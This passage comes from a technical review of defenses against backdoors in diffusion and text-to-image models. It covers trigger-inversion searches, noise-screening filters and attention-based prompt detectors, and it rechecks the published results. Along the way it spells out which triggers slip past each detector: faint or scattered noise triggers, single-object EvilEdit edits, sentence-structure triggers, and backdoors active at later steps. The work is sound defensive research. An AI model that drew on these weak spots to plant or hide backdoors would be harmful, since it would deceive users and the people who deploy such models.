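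$$\lambda_t = \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The same shift appears in BadDiffusion's training loss. With Truong and Le's noise schedule, its scale is 0.50 at step 1,000, 0.48 at step 500 and 0.16 at step 100. The formula doesn't include the trigger, so the scales are the same for a gray box, a stop sign or any other pattern.

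The search then minimizes the squared difference between the network's output and $\lambda_t\tau$, averaged over random noise and randomly chosen steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\,\big\lVert \varepsilon_\theta\big(x_t(\tau,\varepsilon),t\big) - \lambda_t\tau \big\rVert^2$$

Elijah averages the outputs before measuring the distance, so the noise largely cancels. The loss here measures the distance for each output before averaging, so the predicted noise keeps it above zero even at the true trigger.

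To obtain $x_t$, the program adds the candidate trigger to the starting noise and runs the denoiser down to step $t$, then traces the gradient back through every pass. This takes a lot of computation, so *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, the longer successor to *PureDiffusion*, stops after the first 50 denoising steps. Within those steps, BadDiffusion's $\lambda_t$ stays close to 0.50, the value that Elijah uses. More accurate scales can therefore explain little of any improvement over Elijah on BadDiffusion. A more likely reason is that a candidate must keep producing the expected shift while the denoiser is removing it.

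The longer paper also derives scales for the other two attacks. Its scale for TrojDiff is about 0.50 of the shift in the starting noise, which conflicts with the plain noise that Chen and colleagues train the network to output. The derivation matches TrojDiff's noising process to an ordinary sampler and seems to leave out the trigger terms in TrojDiff's own sampler. I trust the attack's published training procedure more than this derivation, and that procedure supports a shift of 0.

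A defender can also measure the scales. Truong and Le plant a known surrogate trigger $\hat r$ in a copy of the suspect model, run it on triggered noise, and calculate how much of the output points in the surrogate's direction:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\cdot\hat r}{\lVert\hat r\rVert^2}$$

The scales depend on the attack but not on the trigger's shape, so they carry over to an unknown trigger from the same attack. A defender who plants a BadDiffusion trigger to investigate a TrojDiff model would measure the wrong scales. The longer paper offers this procedure to defenders who can't see the weights, assuming they can have the model fine-tuned. Fine-tuning would be enough to plant the surrogate, but the search for the real trigger also needs gradients through the network, which the defender can't get from outputs alone.

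A second loss compares two noise samples and is almost the same as the first term of TERD's. The remainders should agree when the trigger is present, because the denoiser moves toward the same target image from both starting points. The main difference is that this loss gets its noisy images by running the denoiser, while TERD computes them from its formula. The framework searches for 30 rounds using the proportional shift, then for 500 using consistency. The first search tends to find patterns that activate the backdoor well, and the second brings them closer to the attacker's original trigger. Starting the consistency search from a working trigger also makes the trigger less likely to shrink to zero, which would satisfy that loss equally well.

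### Searching for images that look alike

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, make no assumption about the network's output shift. Their search uses the finished images and looks for a pattern that makes them resemble one another. A separate, ready-made image encoder turns each generated image into a vector $z_i$, and the loss falls as the vectors come to point in the same direction:

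$$\ell_s = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images. The encoder places pictures of the same kind near each other even when their pixels differ. The method may therefore work against a TrojDiff backdoor that produces many different horses, even though those images have little in common pixel by pixel.

Clean models also have patterns that make their outputs alike. Jiang and colleagues call these natural triggers. They usually lead to images that a person can't make sense of, such as random noise or a solid black square. A search for similarity alone would find them in every model, so the method adds a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how varied an image's pixel values are:

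$$\ell_e = \sum_i \big[\max(H_i - 8.5,\,0) + \max(0.1 - H_i,\,0)\big]$$

The loss does not penalize an image whose entropy $H_i$ lies between 0.1 and 8.5. Nearly blank images fall below this range, and the upper limit is meant to exclude noise. The program keeps adjusting the weight of the penalty so that neither part of the loss dominates.

When Jiang and colleagues left out the penalty, detection accuracy against VillanDiffusion fell from 97 to 51 percent, and the failed searches ended in solid colors or noise. Tightening the range to between 1.0 and 7.5 made little difference. The penalty assumes that the attacker's target is not a blank image, because it steers the search away from any backdoor with such a target.

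### From a recovered trigger to a verdict

A search returns some pattern for every model, clean or not. Elijah judges the pattern partly by how alike the resulting images are, using the average distance between pairs as its uniformity score:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{i\ne j}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

It combines this with total variation, which measures how noisy an image is by adding up the differences between neighboring pixels. An attacker's target image, such as a hat, has smooth areas, while a clean model given an unfamiliar pattern often produces poor, noisy pictures. Low values on both measures therefore suggest a backdoor.

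An and colleagues set the boundary in two ways. If the defender has both clean models and models backdoored by a different attack, a random forest, which combines many small decision trees, learns to separate them by the two measures. If the defender has only clean models, the program sets the threshold so that 5 percent of their scores would fall below it. Raising the threshold reduces the number of missed backdoors but causes more false alarms.

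The *PureDiffusion* line of work compares the suspect model's outputs with each other, so it needs no collection of clean models. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* calculates the average pairwise distance between images generated with the recovered trigger, then does the same for images generated from ordinary noise. It flags the model if the ordinary distance is at least five times the triggered one. For example, if ordinary images are 0.40 apart on average and triggered ones 0.05, the ratio is eight and the model is flagged.

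*Diff-Cleanse* needs no reference. It measures the share of generated images that are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and flags the model if that share reaches half. Jiang and colleagues chose both thresholds from experience.

TERD examines the recovered trigger instead of the images, so it doesn't matter how varied the targets are. At each pixel value it computes the KL divergence between triggered noise, which has mean $r$ and standard deviation $\gamma$, and clean noise:

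$$\tfrac12\big(\gamma^2 + r^2 - 1 - \ln\gamma^2\big)$$

When the trigger leaves the spread of the noise unchanged, $\gamma$ is 1 and the divergence reduces to $r^2/2$. TERD then takes the mean and variance of the divergences over the whole pattern. The table gives both for three simple triggers, the last of which is the scattered trigger from the earlier noise-screening example.

| Trigger | Mean divergence | Variance |
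|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every pixel | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 on 5 percent of pixels, 0 elsewhere | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 up or down on 588 of 3,072 values | 0.024 | 0.002 |

A trigger that covers the whole image raises the mean but may leave the variance at zero. A strong patch gives a much lower mean but a high variance. TERD flags a model if either number is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean models. Alternatively, it trains a one-layer network on both numbers. Whether it would flag the scattered trigger depends on how close to zero the searches on clean models end. Faint triggers are harder to detect, because halving $r$ cuts the mean divergence to a quarter and the variance to a sixteenth.

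The *Dual-Purpose* framework adds this divergence test to its comparison of images and flags a model if either test does. The image comparison fails when a backdoor has several targets, and the divergence test fails when the trigger is faint, so each covers a case the other misses. However, a false alarm from either test is enough to flag a clean model.

To screen individual noise samples with the recovered trigger, Mo and colleagues compare how probable a sample $x$ is under the clean distribution and under the triggered one. When $\gamma$ is 1, this means flagging the sample if

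$$x\cdot r > \tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$$

For the scattered trigger, this cutoff is midway between the clean and triggered averages, about six standard deviations from each. Mistakes would therefore be extremely rare if the defender had recovered the trigger exactly, but errors in the recovered pattern narrow that margin.

### Searching for a trigger in the prompt

These searches work because a defender can change a noise pattern slightly and see whether the loss falls. A prompt can't be changed slightly in this way because its tokens come from a fixed list, so a defender searching over real text has to try whole tokens. The text encoder in the original Stable Diffusion has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. At a thousand trials a second, a program could test every single token in under a minute, but all pairs would take 28 days and all sequences of three about 3,800 years. These times assume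 that each trial runs only the text encoder, since generating an image for every candidate would take far longer.

One way around this is to search among the vectors that represent tokens, which can vary smoothly, and then choose the real token nearest to the result. That last step can destroy the effect, because the best vector may lie far from any real token. Finding a vector that produces the suspected output also isn't evidence of a backdoor, because a search with enough freedom could make a clean model produce many things. For example, one form of personalization optimizes the vector for a new word until a clean model, with its weights unchanged, draws the user's dog.

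The statistics used to detect a backdoor don't carry over well to text prompts. Clean noise has a known distribution, so a defender can measure how far a trigger departs from it, but ordinary prompts have no such simple description. Similar images are also less suspicious, since any clean model will produce similar images for a prompt like "a stop sign". To recognize a replaced object, the defender has to compare the image with the prompt's intended meaning.

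Recovering the trigger is easier if the attacker has changed only the text encoder, as Struppek and colleagues did. The original CLIP encoder is public, so a defender can give the same prompts to both encoders and look for a character or token that makes their outputs diverge. If the trigger is as short as one Cyrillic letter, the defender could test every candidate in a few ordinary prompts. Longer phrases would again have too many combinations to test, and harmless fine-tuning can also make the outputs diverge. The comparison would also miss BadT2I and EvilEdit, which alter the denoiser.

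For backdoors in the denoiser, a defender could start with the tokens that change a caption's vectors most, since VillanDiffusion's caption triggers depend on such a change. Unusual strings also do this in a clean encoder, so the defender would still have to run each shortlisted token through the denoiser. The shortlist might also miss triggers made of ordinary words, such as EvilEdit's "beautiful cat".

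The papers on noise triggers leave prompt triggers to other defenses. Jiang and colleagues suggest checking the text encoder or the distribution of generated images. The *Dual-Purpose* framework points to T2IShield and CopyrightShield, which analyze text encoders and attention layers. A defender who already has a suspicious prompt has much less to search, because the trigger must be among its few dozen tokens.

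## Testing trigger inversion on models with known backdoors

Researchers measure how well these searches work by running them on clean models and on models they have backdoored themselves with the attackers' published code. They count the hits and false alarms, and can also compare each recovered trigger with the real one. The main tests of Elijah, TERD, PureDiffusion and Diff-Cleanse all use the same three attacks: BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Each method was nearly perfect in at least some of its developers' own tests, but Elijah and TERD did much worse in some reruns by other groups.

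### Elijah's original results

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The collection covered 13 samplers and included DDPMs, score-based models and latent diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 or on the CelebA-HQ set of celebrity faces. The researchers got some of the backdoored models from the attacks' developers and trained the rest with the official code.

For each attack, An and colleagues trained the random forest on 80 percent of the clean models and on models backdoored by other attacks, then tested it on the remaining clean models and all the models backdoored by that attack. Elijah correctly classified 98.36 percent of the test models for TrojDiff, which would fit a single error among 61 models, and 100 percent for the other two attacks. When they instead used only clean models to set a threshold on how alike the images were, accuracy was 92 percent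 for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10 and 100 percent in all other cases.

Elijah also caught TrojDiff backdoors with triggers from 3 to 9 pixels wide, and BadDiffusion backdoors with poisoning rates from 5 to 90 percent.

This test is fairer because the training set excludes the tested attack, but the three attacks are similar, since they all shift the starting noise by a fixed pattern. An and colleagues had also tuned $\lambda$ on some of their models, so the test was not fully independent of the design.

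### TERD's results and its rerun of Elijah

For each attack, Mo and colleagues trained 20 backdoored models on CIFAR-10 for each of six combinations of trigger and target, 120 in total, and compared them with 100 clean models. TERD made no errors, whether it used its small trained network or thresholds from clean models alone. The detectors set up on CIFAR-10 also made no errors on models trained on CelebA and CelebA-HQ.

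Each search on CIFAR-10 took between 11 and 24 minutes on one data-center graphics card, less than 1 percent of the time needed to train such a model from scratch. Without the search's refinement stage, the trained detector wrongly flagged two thirds of the clean models on average. It missed 22 percent of the backdoored ones when the search ran without the initial estimate.

The recovered triggers differed from the real ones by an average Euclidean distance of 4.3 for TrojDiff, 20.7 for BadDiffusion and 30.0 for VillanDiffusion. A CIFAR-10 input has 3,072 values, so the typical error per value was 0.08, 0.37 and 0.54 respectively, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the input noise. TERD can tolerate such errors when checking a model for a backdoor, because it only checks whether the recovered pattern is far enough from zero.

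A perfect score on this many models does not rule out mistakes in practice. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 3 percent would flag none of 100 clean models about one time in 20. If backdoors are rare, most of that detector's alarms would be false. The 120 backdoored models per attack also contain only six trigger-target combinations, so they are less varied than 120 models could be.

Mo and colleagues ran Elijah on the same models. They report a true positive rate (TPR) and a true negative rate (TNR), defined as the shares of "benign or backdoor" models identified correctly, in that order. So their "positive" is a clean model, whereas in most papers on detection it is a backdoored one. The TPR and TNR they report are 100 and 51.67 percent for BadDiffusion, 0 and 100 percent for TrojDiff, and 3 and 62.33 percent for VillanDiffusion.

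The numbers support this reading. Every TPR is a whole percentage, as expected with 100 clean models, and 51.67 percent is 62 out of 120 backdoored models. The 62.33 percent figure doesn't match any whole number of models out of 120, and the paper doesn't explain why. The table shows the results converted to detection and false alarm rates.

| Attack | Detection, trained forest | False alarms, trained forest | Detection, clean models only | False alarms, clean models only |
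|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 51.67% | 0% | 21.55% | 32% |
| TrojDiff | 100% | 100% | 47.50% | 40% |
| VillanDiffusion | 62.33% | 97% | 58.33% | 50% |

Elijah detected 100 percent of the models backdoored with TrojDiff, but it also flagged every clean model, so it did not distinguish between them. For VillanDiffusion, the trained forest flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones.

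### Why the results for Elijah differ

The training sets were very different. An and colleagues trained their forest on about 120 clean models, plus backdoored models from other attacks. Mo and colleagues trained their own detector on 5 clean models and 50 backdoored ones, all with BadDiffusion's gray box as the trigger and a hat as the target, and they appear to have used the same small set for Elijah. A forest trained on ten times as many backdoored models as clean ones will tend to classify an unfamiliar model as backdoored, which would fit the false alarm rates of 97 and 100 percent.

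It doesn't explain why Elijah flagged no clean models in the BadDiffusion comparison and all of them in the TrojDiff comparison. A clean model has no attack in it, so the same forest should give the same false alarm rate on the same clean models. Either the clean models or the way Mo and colleagues processed them must have changed. The attacks come with separate code, and Elijah's two image measures may vary between implementations. The VillanDiffusion test also used EDM, a different type of diffusion model.

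The results for clean models support the same conclusion. Elijah's threshold should flag about 5 percent of clean models, or at most about 10 percent if a low score on either measure is enough to flag a model, but in the rerun it flagged 32 to 50 percent. The clean models in the rerun probably differed from those used to set the threshold, unless the rerun departed from Elijah's procedure.

The choice of targets probably mattered as well. Mo and colleagues gave a third of their TrojDiff models a fixed Mickey Mouse target. The rest produced varied images of horses or handwritten sevens, which Elijah's image comparison is poorly suited to catch. An and colleagues appear to have tested only fixed target images.

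In a third test, Jiang and colleagues ran Elijah on their own collection of 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, training the random forest as the original paper describes. Elijah correctly classified all the BadDiffusion models and all the TrojDiff models, though the TrojDiff models apparently had only fixed target images. This suggests that the training set and varied targets in Mo and colleagues' test explain much of Elijah's poor performance there against the same two attacks.

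Elijah still performed poorly against VillanDiffusion. Its accuracy was 62 percent on CIFAR-10 models with fast, mostly deterministic samplers and 50 percent on latent diffusion models. The triggers it recovered produced the target in only 9 percent of samples from those CIFAR-10 models and in none from the latent diffusion models. The mismatch between Elijah's fixed $\lambda$ and VillanDiffusion's doubled correction may explain part of the failure.

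Two of Jiang and colleagues' results are harder to explain. On TrojDiff, Elijah's recovered triggers always produced the target image, although its loss gives no reason to expect this. Real networks must respond to these triggers in a way the derivation omits. On VillanDiffusion models that generate faces with the same fast samplers, Elijah classified every model correctly even though its triggers never produced the target, so a defender would get a correct warning without a picture of the target to confirm it. The forest had evidently learned some other difference between clean and backdoored models.

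### Harder triggers

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* compares PureDiffusion with Elijah and TERD on 100 clean and 200 backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The default triggers, such as a gray box and a small stop sign, come from the papers that introduced the attacks. Truong and Le also chose harder triggers, including warning signs and a larger stop sign. Each cell in the table gives the share of backdoored models caught (TPR), followed by the false alarm rate, both in percent.

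| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, default | 89 / 53 | 96 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 25 / 50 | 12 / 0 | 93 / 0 |
| TrojDiff, default | 43 / 13 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 16 / 17 | 65 / 0 | 98 / 0 |
| VillanDiffusion, default | 12 / 40 | 89 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 8 / 32 | 6 / 14 | 76 / 4 |

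With default triggers, TERD did nearly as well as in its developers' own test. With difficult triggers, it missed most of the BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion backdoors. PureDiffusion did much better, but it still missed almost a quarter of the difficult VillanDiffusion backdoors, which is more than the "slight decrease" the paper describes. One PureDiffusion search took about 40 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

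The difficulty of trigger inversion depends on the combination of trigger and target. In two DDPM experiments with the same warning sign as the trigger, TERD's recovered pattern produced the target in 97 percent of samples when the target was a cat, but never when it was a hat. With the large stop sign as the trigger and the hat as the target, Elijah's and TERD's patterns never worked, while PureDiffusion's worked 69 percent of the time. Testing only a few combinations can therefore make a method look much better or worse than it is.

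TERD's false alarm rate for VillanDiffusion oddly rises from 4 to 14 percent when the triggers become difficult, even though false alarms come from clean models, which contain no triggers. Repeated searches with different random starts might explain this, but the paper doesn't mention any.

Elijah's default results are also oddly close to Mo and colleagues' figures, even though the two papers define TPR and TNR in opposite ways. Truong and Le report TPRs of 89, 43 and 12 percent and TNRs of 47, 87 and 60 percent for the three attacks. If they had copied Mo and colleagues' labels for Elijah, its true detection rates would be 47, 87 and 60 percent, with false alarm rates of 11, 57 and 88 percent. Elijah does badly under either definition, but the table above follows Truong and Le's stated one because their accuracy figures give TPR twice the weight of TNR, as they should with twice as many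 backdoored models as clean ones.

In another experiment, Truong and Le gave each backdoored model three targets. Comparing the generated images detected only 52 percent of these models, while the KL divergence test on the recovered trigger detected 97 percent. Together, the two tests detected 98 percent.

The false alarm rates in this experiment are inconsistent, however. The rate was 6.8 percent for the image comparison alone but 1.1 percent for the combined tests. PureDiffusion flags a model if either test does, so adding a test can't remove false alarms. The figures must come from separate runs or from a different rule for flagging models.

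### What the defenders already knew

Diff-Cleanse, Jiang and colleagues' own method, was 97 percent accurate for VillanDiffusion on CIFAR-10 with the fast samplers and 100 percent accurate in every other group. The triggers it recovered for VillanDiffusion produced the target in 83 to 100 percent of samples, far more often than Elijah's did. For TrojDiff backdoors that produce a class of images, such as horses, the success rate was just over 70 percent.

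These results depended on some knowledge of the attack. The algorithm in Jiang and colleagues' appendix lowers the similarity cutoff from 0.9 to 0.75 for class targets. They also used the slow DDPM sampler to search BadDiffusion models and the faster DDIM sampler for the other attacks. A defender with an unknown model wouldn't know which settings to choose.

TERD and PureDiffusion had similar help. TERD estimates a blending factor only for TrojDiff, and PureDiffusion's scales depend on the attack. A defender could try all the settings, but each additional attempt raises the chance of a false alarm on a clean model, and the published rates don't account for this.

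The tests therefore provide good evidence that defenders can recover many triggers from known families of attack, but little evidence about triggers that don't act as a fixed shift in the noise. They also don't cover large text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, because the tested models generate small images or faces without a prompt.

*A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* (2026) introduces DIFFDEFEND, a newer method that searches for a trigger using several denoising steps and then judges the images with Elijah's two measures. The paper reports accuracy near 100 percent on the same three types of model and the same number of samplers as Elijah's original test. However, the method assumes that the network's output shifts in proportion to the trigger. This relation broke down in small synthetic experiments when the trigger was too strong, and the paper says it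 may also weaken in text-to-image models, where the prompt affects the output too.

### Screening the starting noise

A defender can also check each noise sample before the model uses it. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a filter that needs neither a recovered trigger nor access to the model. The filter sorts a sample's values into 50 bins and calculates the KL divergence between this histogram and one for clean Gaussian noise.

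Clean samples also vary slightly, with an average score of 0.031 and a standard deviation of 0.012 on CIFAR-10. Sui and colleagues set the threshold three standard deviations above the average, at 0.067. Noise containing TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger scored 0.183 on average, and noise with BadDiffusion's eyeglasses scored 0.269. The filter caught all the triggered samples and passed 99.8 percent of the clean ones. It did equally well on CelebA, where the threshold was 0.016 because larger images contain more values and so give steadier histograms.

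In the TrojDiff test, the filter may mostly have detected weakened noise rather than the Hello Kitty picture. TrojDiff reduced the noise to 60 percent of its normal strength before blending in the picture, and that reduction alone would give a divergence of about 0.19.

Mo and colleagues tested TERD's own filter, which relies on the recovered trigger, on 50,000 noise samples and found no errors for any of the three attacks. Once the search for the trigger was complete, each check took less than 0.003 seconds.

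The two filters miss different triggers. A histogram doesn't record where values are, so DisDet would miss the scattered trigger from the earlier noise-screening example. If half of its shifts are positive and half are negative, that trigger adds only about 0.0006 to the divergence, a twentieth of the standard deviation among clean samples. TERD's filter would catch it, given an accurate copy of the trigger. DisDet would probably also miss a patch 3 pixels wide, which covers less than 1 percent of the values. Sui and colleagues did not specifically study patches, but they did design triggers that evade their own filter.

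TERD's filter fails when the search recovers the wrong pattern, which may happen with Truong and Le's difficult triggers. DisDet could still catch a large, strong trigger in that case, so a defender might reasonably use both. A false alarm does very little harm, because the program can draw new noise. Screening is only necessary when the noise comes from someone else or from untrusted software.

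## Spotting a triggered prompt from the model's internal values

A defender with white-box access can look for prompt triggers by running each prompt through the model and inspecting the intermediate values. Screening the starting noise doesn't help against these attacks, because they use ordinary noise. False alarms do more harm here than in noise screening, because a program can replace a suspicious noise sample but not a user's request.

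### Attention maps that grow alike

In a clean model, the cross-attention maps for "dog" and "beach" highlight different parts of the picture. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed that a trigger makes the maps of the other words resemble its own, which they call assimilation. They attribute this to the fact that a trigger can only force a fixed target onto every prompt by suppressing what the other words would contribute.

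The simpler of their two tests measures how much the maps differ. The program averages each token's map over all 50 denoising steps to get $M^{(i)}$, averages those maps over the $L$ tokens to get $\bar M$, and computes

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\lVert M^{(i)} - \bar M \big\rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose a prompt has two tokens and the image has two locations. If the first token's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the second's are 0.2 and 0.8, each token's map lies 0.42 from the average map, so $F$ is 0.42. If a trigger changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.45 for the first token and 0.45 and 0.55 for the second, $F$ drops to 0.07. On real maps, T2IShield flags a prompt when $F$ is below 2.5.

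A single number can't capture where in the image the words' maps differ, so the second test reduces each map to 20 numbers. It then computes the covariance matrix of those numbers, which records how they vary together from word to word. The test takes the matrix's logarithm so that ordinary linear methods work on it, and uses linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, to separate clean prompts from triggered ones.

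Wang and colleagues used 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 triggered ones to choose the threshold and train the classifier. They tested both methods on another 3,000 of each, with different triggers and targets. The attacks were Rickrolling, which Struppek and colleagues built into the text encoder, and VillanDiffusion, which here altered the denoiser through an adapter. Wang and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged prompts that carried a trigger, rather than false alarm rates. The false alarm rates below are derived from their figures, assuming that each attack's test had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, as the test set did overall.

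| Test | Attack | Detection rate | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Rickrolling | 97.8% | 8% |
| Norm | VillanDiffusion | 95.8% | 49% |
| Covariance | Rickrolling | 85.8% | 3% |
| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 95.0% | 23% |

Blocking a quarter or half of all clean prompts would make a service unusable. The false alarm rates probably differed so much at the same threshold because the clean prompts ran through different models. VillanDiffusion fine-tunes the denoiser on captioned faces, which may change the attention maps of ordinary prompts too.

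The covariance test also depends on which attack supplied its training examples. When trained only on examples from VillanDiffusion, it detected just 67.6 percent of the Rickrolling prompts. The norm test generalized better between these two attacks, probably because it has only one number to set.

### Where assimilation breaks down

Both of these attacks replace the whole picture. With EvilEdit, the phrase "beautiful cat" changes only one object, and the rest of the prompt still has to produce the sofa, the window and the light, so the other words' maps don't have to merge. BackdoorDM, a benchmark of attacks and defenses for diffusion models, reports assimilation with backdoors that produce a fixed image, but not with EvilEdit.

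In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues traced the same limit to the network's neurons. They masked an ordinary word in a triggered prompt and measured how much the neurons' activity changed. It barely changed with the Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion attacks, which showed that the trigger had made the other words almost irrelevant, but it did change with BadT2I and EvilEdit, where those words still mattered.

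They then compared T2IShield with their own detector, NaviT2I, on captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with descriptions. The table gives the AUROC for each backdoor.

| Backdoor and what it changes | T2IShield, norm | T2IShield, covariance | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 0.954 | 0.941 | 0.999 |
| Rickrolling, style only | 0.503 | 0.802 | 0.998 |
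| VillanDiffusion, whole image | 0.848 | 0.926 | 0.989 |
| BadT2I, patch, one-character trigger | 0.512 | 0.621 | 0.970 |
| BadT2I, patch, sentence trigger | 0.487 | 0.707 | 0.897 |
| Personalization, one object | 0.630 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| EvilEdit, one object | 0.512 | 0.578 | 0.855 |

Both Rickrolling backdoors sit in the text encoder and use the same kind of trigger, but the norm test scores 0.954 when the target is a whole prompt and falls to chance when the target is a style. So whether the test fails depends on what the backdoor does to the picture as well as where the attacker hid it.

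### Attention to the end of the prompt

In response, the T2IShield group studied how the attention maps change during generation. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the end-of-text token, which CLIP's text encoder adds to every prompt and whose vector summarizes the prompt as a whole. In the early denoising steps, attention to this token changes more slowly with triggered prompts than with clean ones. The researchers suggest that the quick change with clean prompts reflects attention moving from the summary to the individual words.

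The simpler version of their detector, DAA-I, measures how far the end token's map moves from one step to the next and subtracts the average movement of the other tokens' maps:

$$\sum_{j}\Big(\lVert M_{\text{end}}^{\,j+1}-M_{\text{end}}^{\,j}\rVert_F-\text{average over other tokens of }\lVert M_i^{\,j+1}-M_i^{\,j}\rVert_F\Big)$$

The sum over a few early steps is positive for most clean prompts and negative for most triggered ones. DAA-I flags prompts whose sum is at or below 0.00048. Using the beginning-of-text token instead of the end token lowered the average AUROC from 0.86 to 0.67, so the signal seems specific to the end token.

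A second version, DAA-S, takes into account that the maps influence one another. It gives each token a number and lets the numbers evolve by the equation

$$\dot X = FX + cA^tX$$

The matrix $F$ makes each token's number decay, ten times as fast for the end token as for the others. The matrix $A^t$ pulls together the numbers of tokens whose maps look alike, and $c$ sets the strength of that pull. DAA-S then compares the end token's changes with the average change, as before. Wang and colleagues prove that the numbers always stabilize, but this holds for both clean and triggered prompts, so the evidence that the score separates them comes entirely from experiments.

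Those experiments compared triggered prompts with the same prompts minus the trigger, so a detector couldn't succeed by noticing a difference in subject. The researchers also discarded triggered prompts that failed to produce the target. They added a fifth attack, IBA, whose trigger is a sentence structure. For example, a backdoored model might respond normally to "The child drew on big paper at table" but produce the target for "The child at table drew on big paper". IBA's training also penalizes unusual traces of the trigger inside the model.

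| Attack | AUROC, T2IShield norm | AUROC, DAA-S | F1, T2IShield norm | F1, DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 97% | 99% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.89 | 0.99 | 80% | 97% |
| EvilEdit | 0.57 | 0.80 | 8% | 75% |
| IBA | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1% | 67% |
| BadT2I | 0.60 | 0.61 | 22% | 60% |

The F1 score combines precision and the detection rate, and is low if either is low. On IBA, the older test separated triggered prompts from clean ones well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but at its threshold of 2.5 it caught almost none of the triggered ones. DAA-S uses a threshold chosen with examples from all five attacks, including IBA. Most of its apparent lead on IBA therefore comes from a better threshold, while its lead on EvilEdit comes from better separation of triggered and clean prompts. Neither method separates them well on BadT2I, which in this test inserted a specific object.

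DAA-S did best on long prompts and was nearly perfect on Rickrolling prompts of more than 60 tokens. Wang and colleagues suspect that a trigger has to act more strongly when it competes with more words. The detector's F1 and AUROC also stayed above 90 percent when they moved the altered text encoder into two other Stable Diffusion models and kept the same threshold.

### Masking one word at a time

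NaviT2I, the detector of Zhai and colleagues, doesn't need the other words to behave abnormally. It asks how much each word matters to the network, compared with how much it matters to the meaning of the prompt. The program leaves out common words such as "the" and "on", which would make poor triggers because they occur all the time. It replaces each remaining word in turn with a blank token and runs the first denoising step. The score for word $k$ is

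$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\lVert T(c)-T(c_k)\rVert_2}$$

Here $c$ is the full prompt, $c_k$ is the prompt without word $k$, and $T$ is the text encoder. The numerator $\delta$ sums the average activation change in each layer of the denoiser. Dividing by the change in the text vectors corrects for words that naturally carry a lot of meaning.

The prompt's suspicion score is its largest $V_k$ divided by the mean of the values below the 75th percentile. Suppose five words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0. The 75th percentile is 1.1, the mean of the three values below it is 0.97, and the score is 3.1. If the last value were 1.2, the score would be only 1.2.

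Zhai and colleagues have two reasons for stopping after the first step. One is a theorem. For a well-trained model, it limits the difference that a change of prompt can make to the predicted noise, and the limit shrinks in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_t$ describes the noise remaining at step $t$. This factor is 0.61 when $\sigma_t$ is 1 and about 0.000004 when it is 0.2. The other reason is an experiment in which they switched between a clean and a triggered prompt partway through generation. The finished picture followed whichever prompt came first, even when the second one controlled more of the steps.

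The theorem describes a model that has learned its data perfectly, but an attacker can train a model that departs from this. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues found one such case, a version of the personalization attack based on DreamBooth, a common personalization method. It disturbed the noise predictions mainly at middle and late steps, and NaviT2I scored only 0.658 on it. NaviT2I's score of 0.998 in the table above is for a personalization backdoor triggered by "* car".

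Masking single words also works less well against long triggers. If the trigger is the sentence "I like this photo", masking one word may leave enough of it to activate the backdoor. This fits the lower score for BadT2I's sentence trigger. EvilEdit remains the hardest case, with an AUROC of 0.855 and an accuracy of 71.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Turning attention up and down

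These methods observe a model during ordinary generation or remove words from its input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb the attention itself. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax turns them into weights:

$$R^\lambda = \text{softmax}\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, their normal weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying the scores by $\lambda=0.2$ evens out the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, while $\lambda=10$ gives the first token almost all the weight. SET applies five such factors, from 0.2 to 20, during the first five denoising steps and records how far each one moves the cross-attention output from its normal value. It then trains a small network to map the records of 1,000 clean prompts close together, and flags prompts that land outside a learned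 radius.

Li and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. For $\lambda$ close to 1, the average movement grows like $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, so clean and triggered prompts will separate if they have different values of $\Gamma$. However, the theorem assumes that these values differ, and a defender needs to know whether they do. It also covers only small disturbances, while SET uses large ones.

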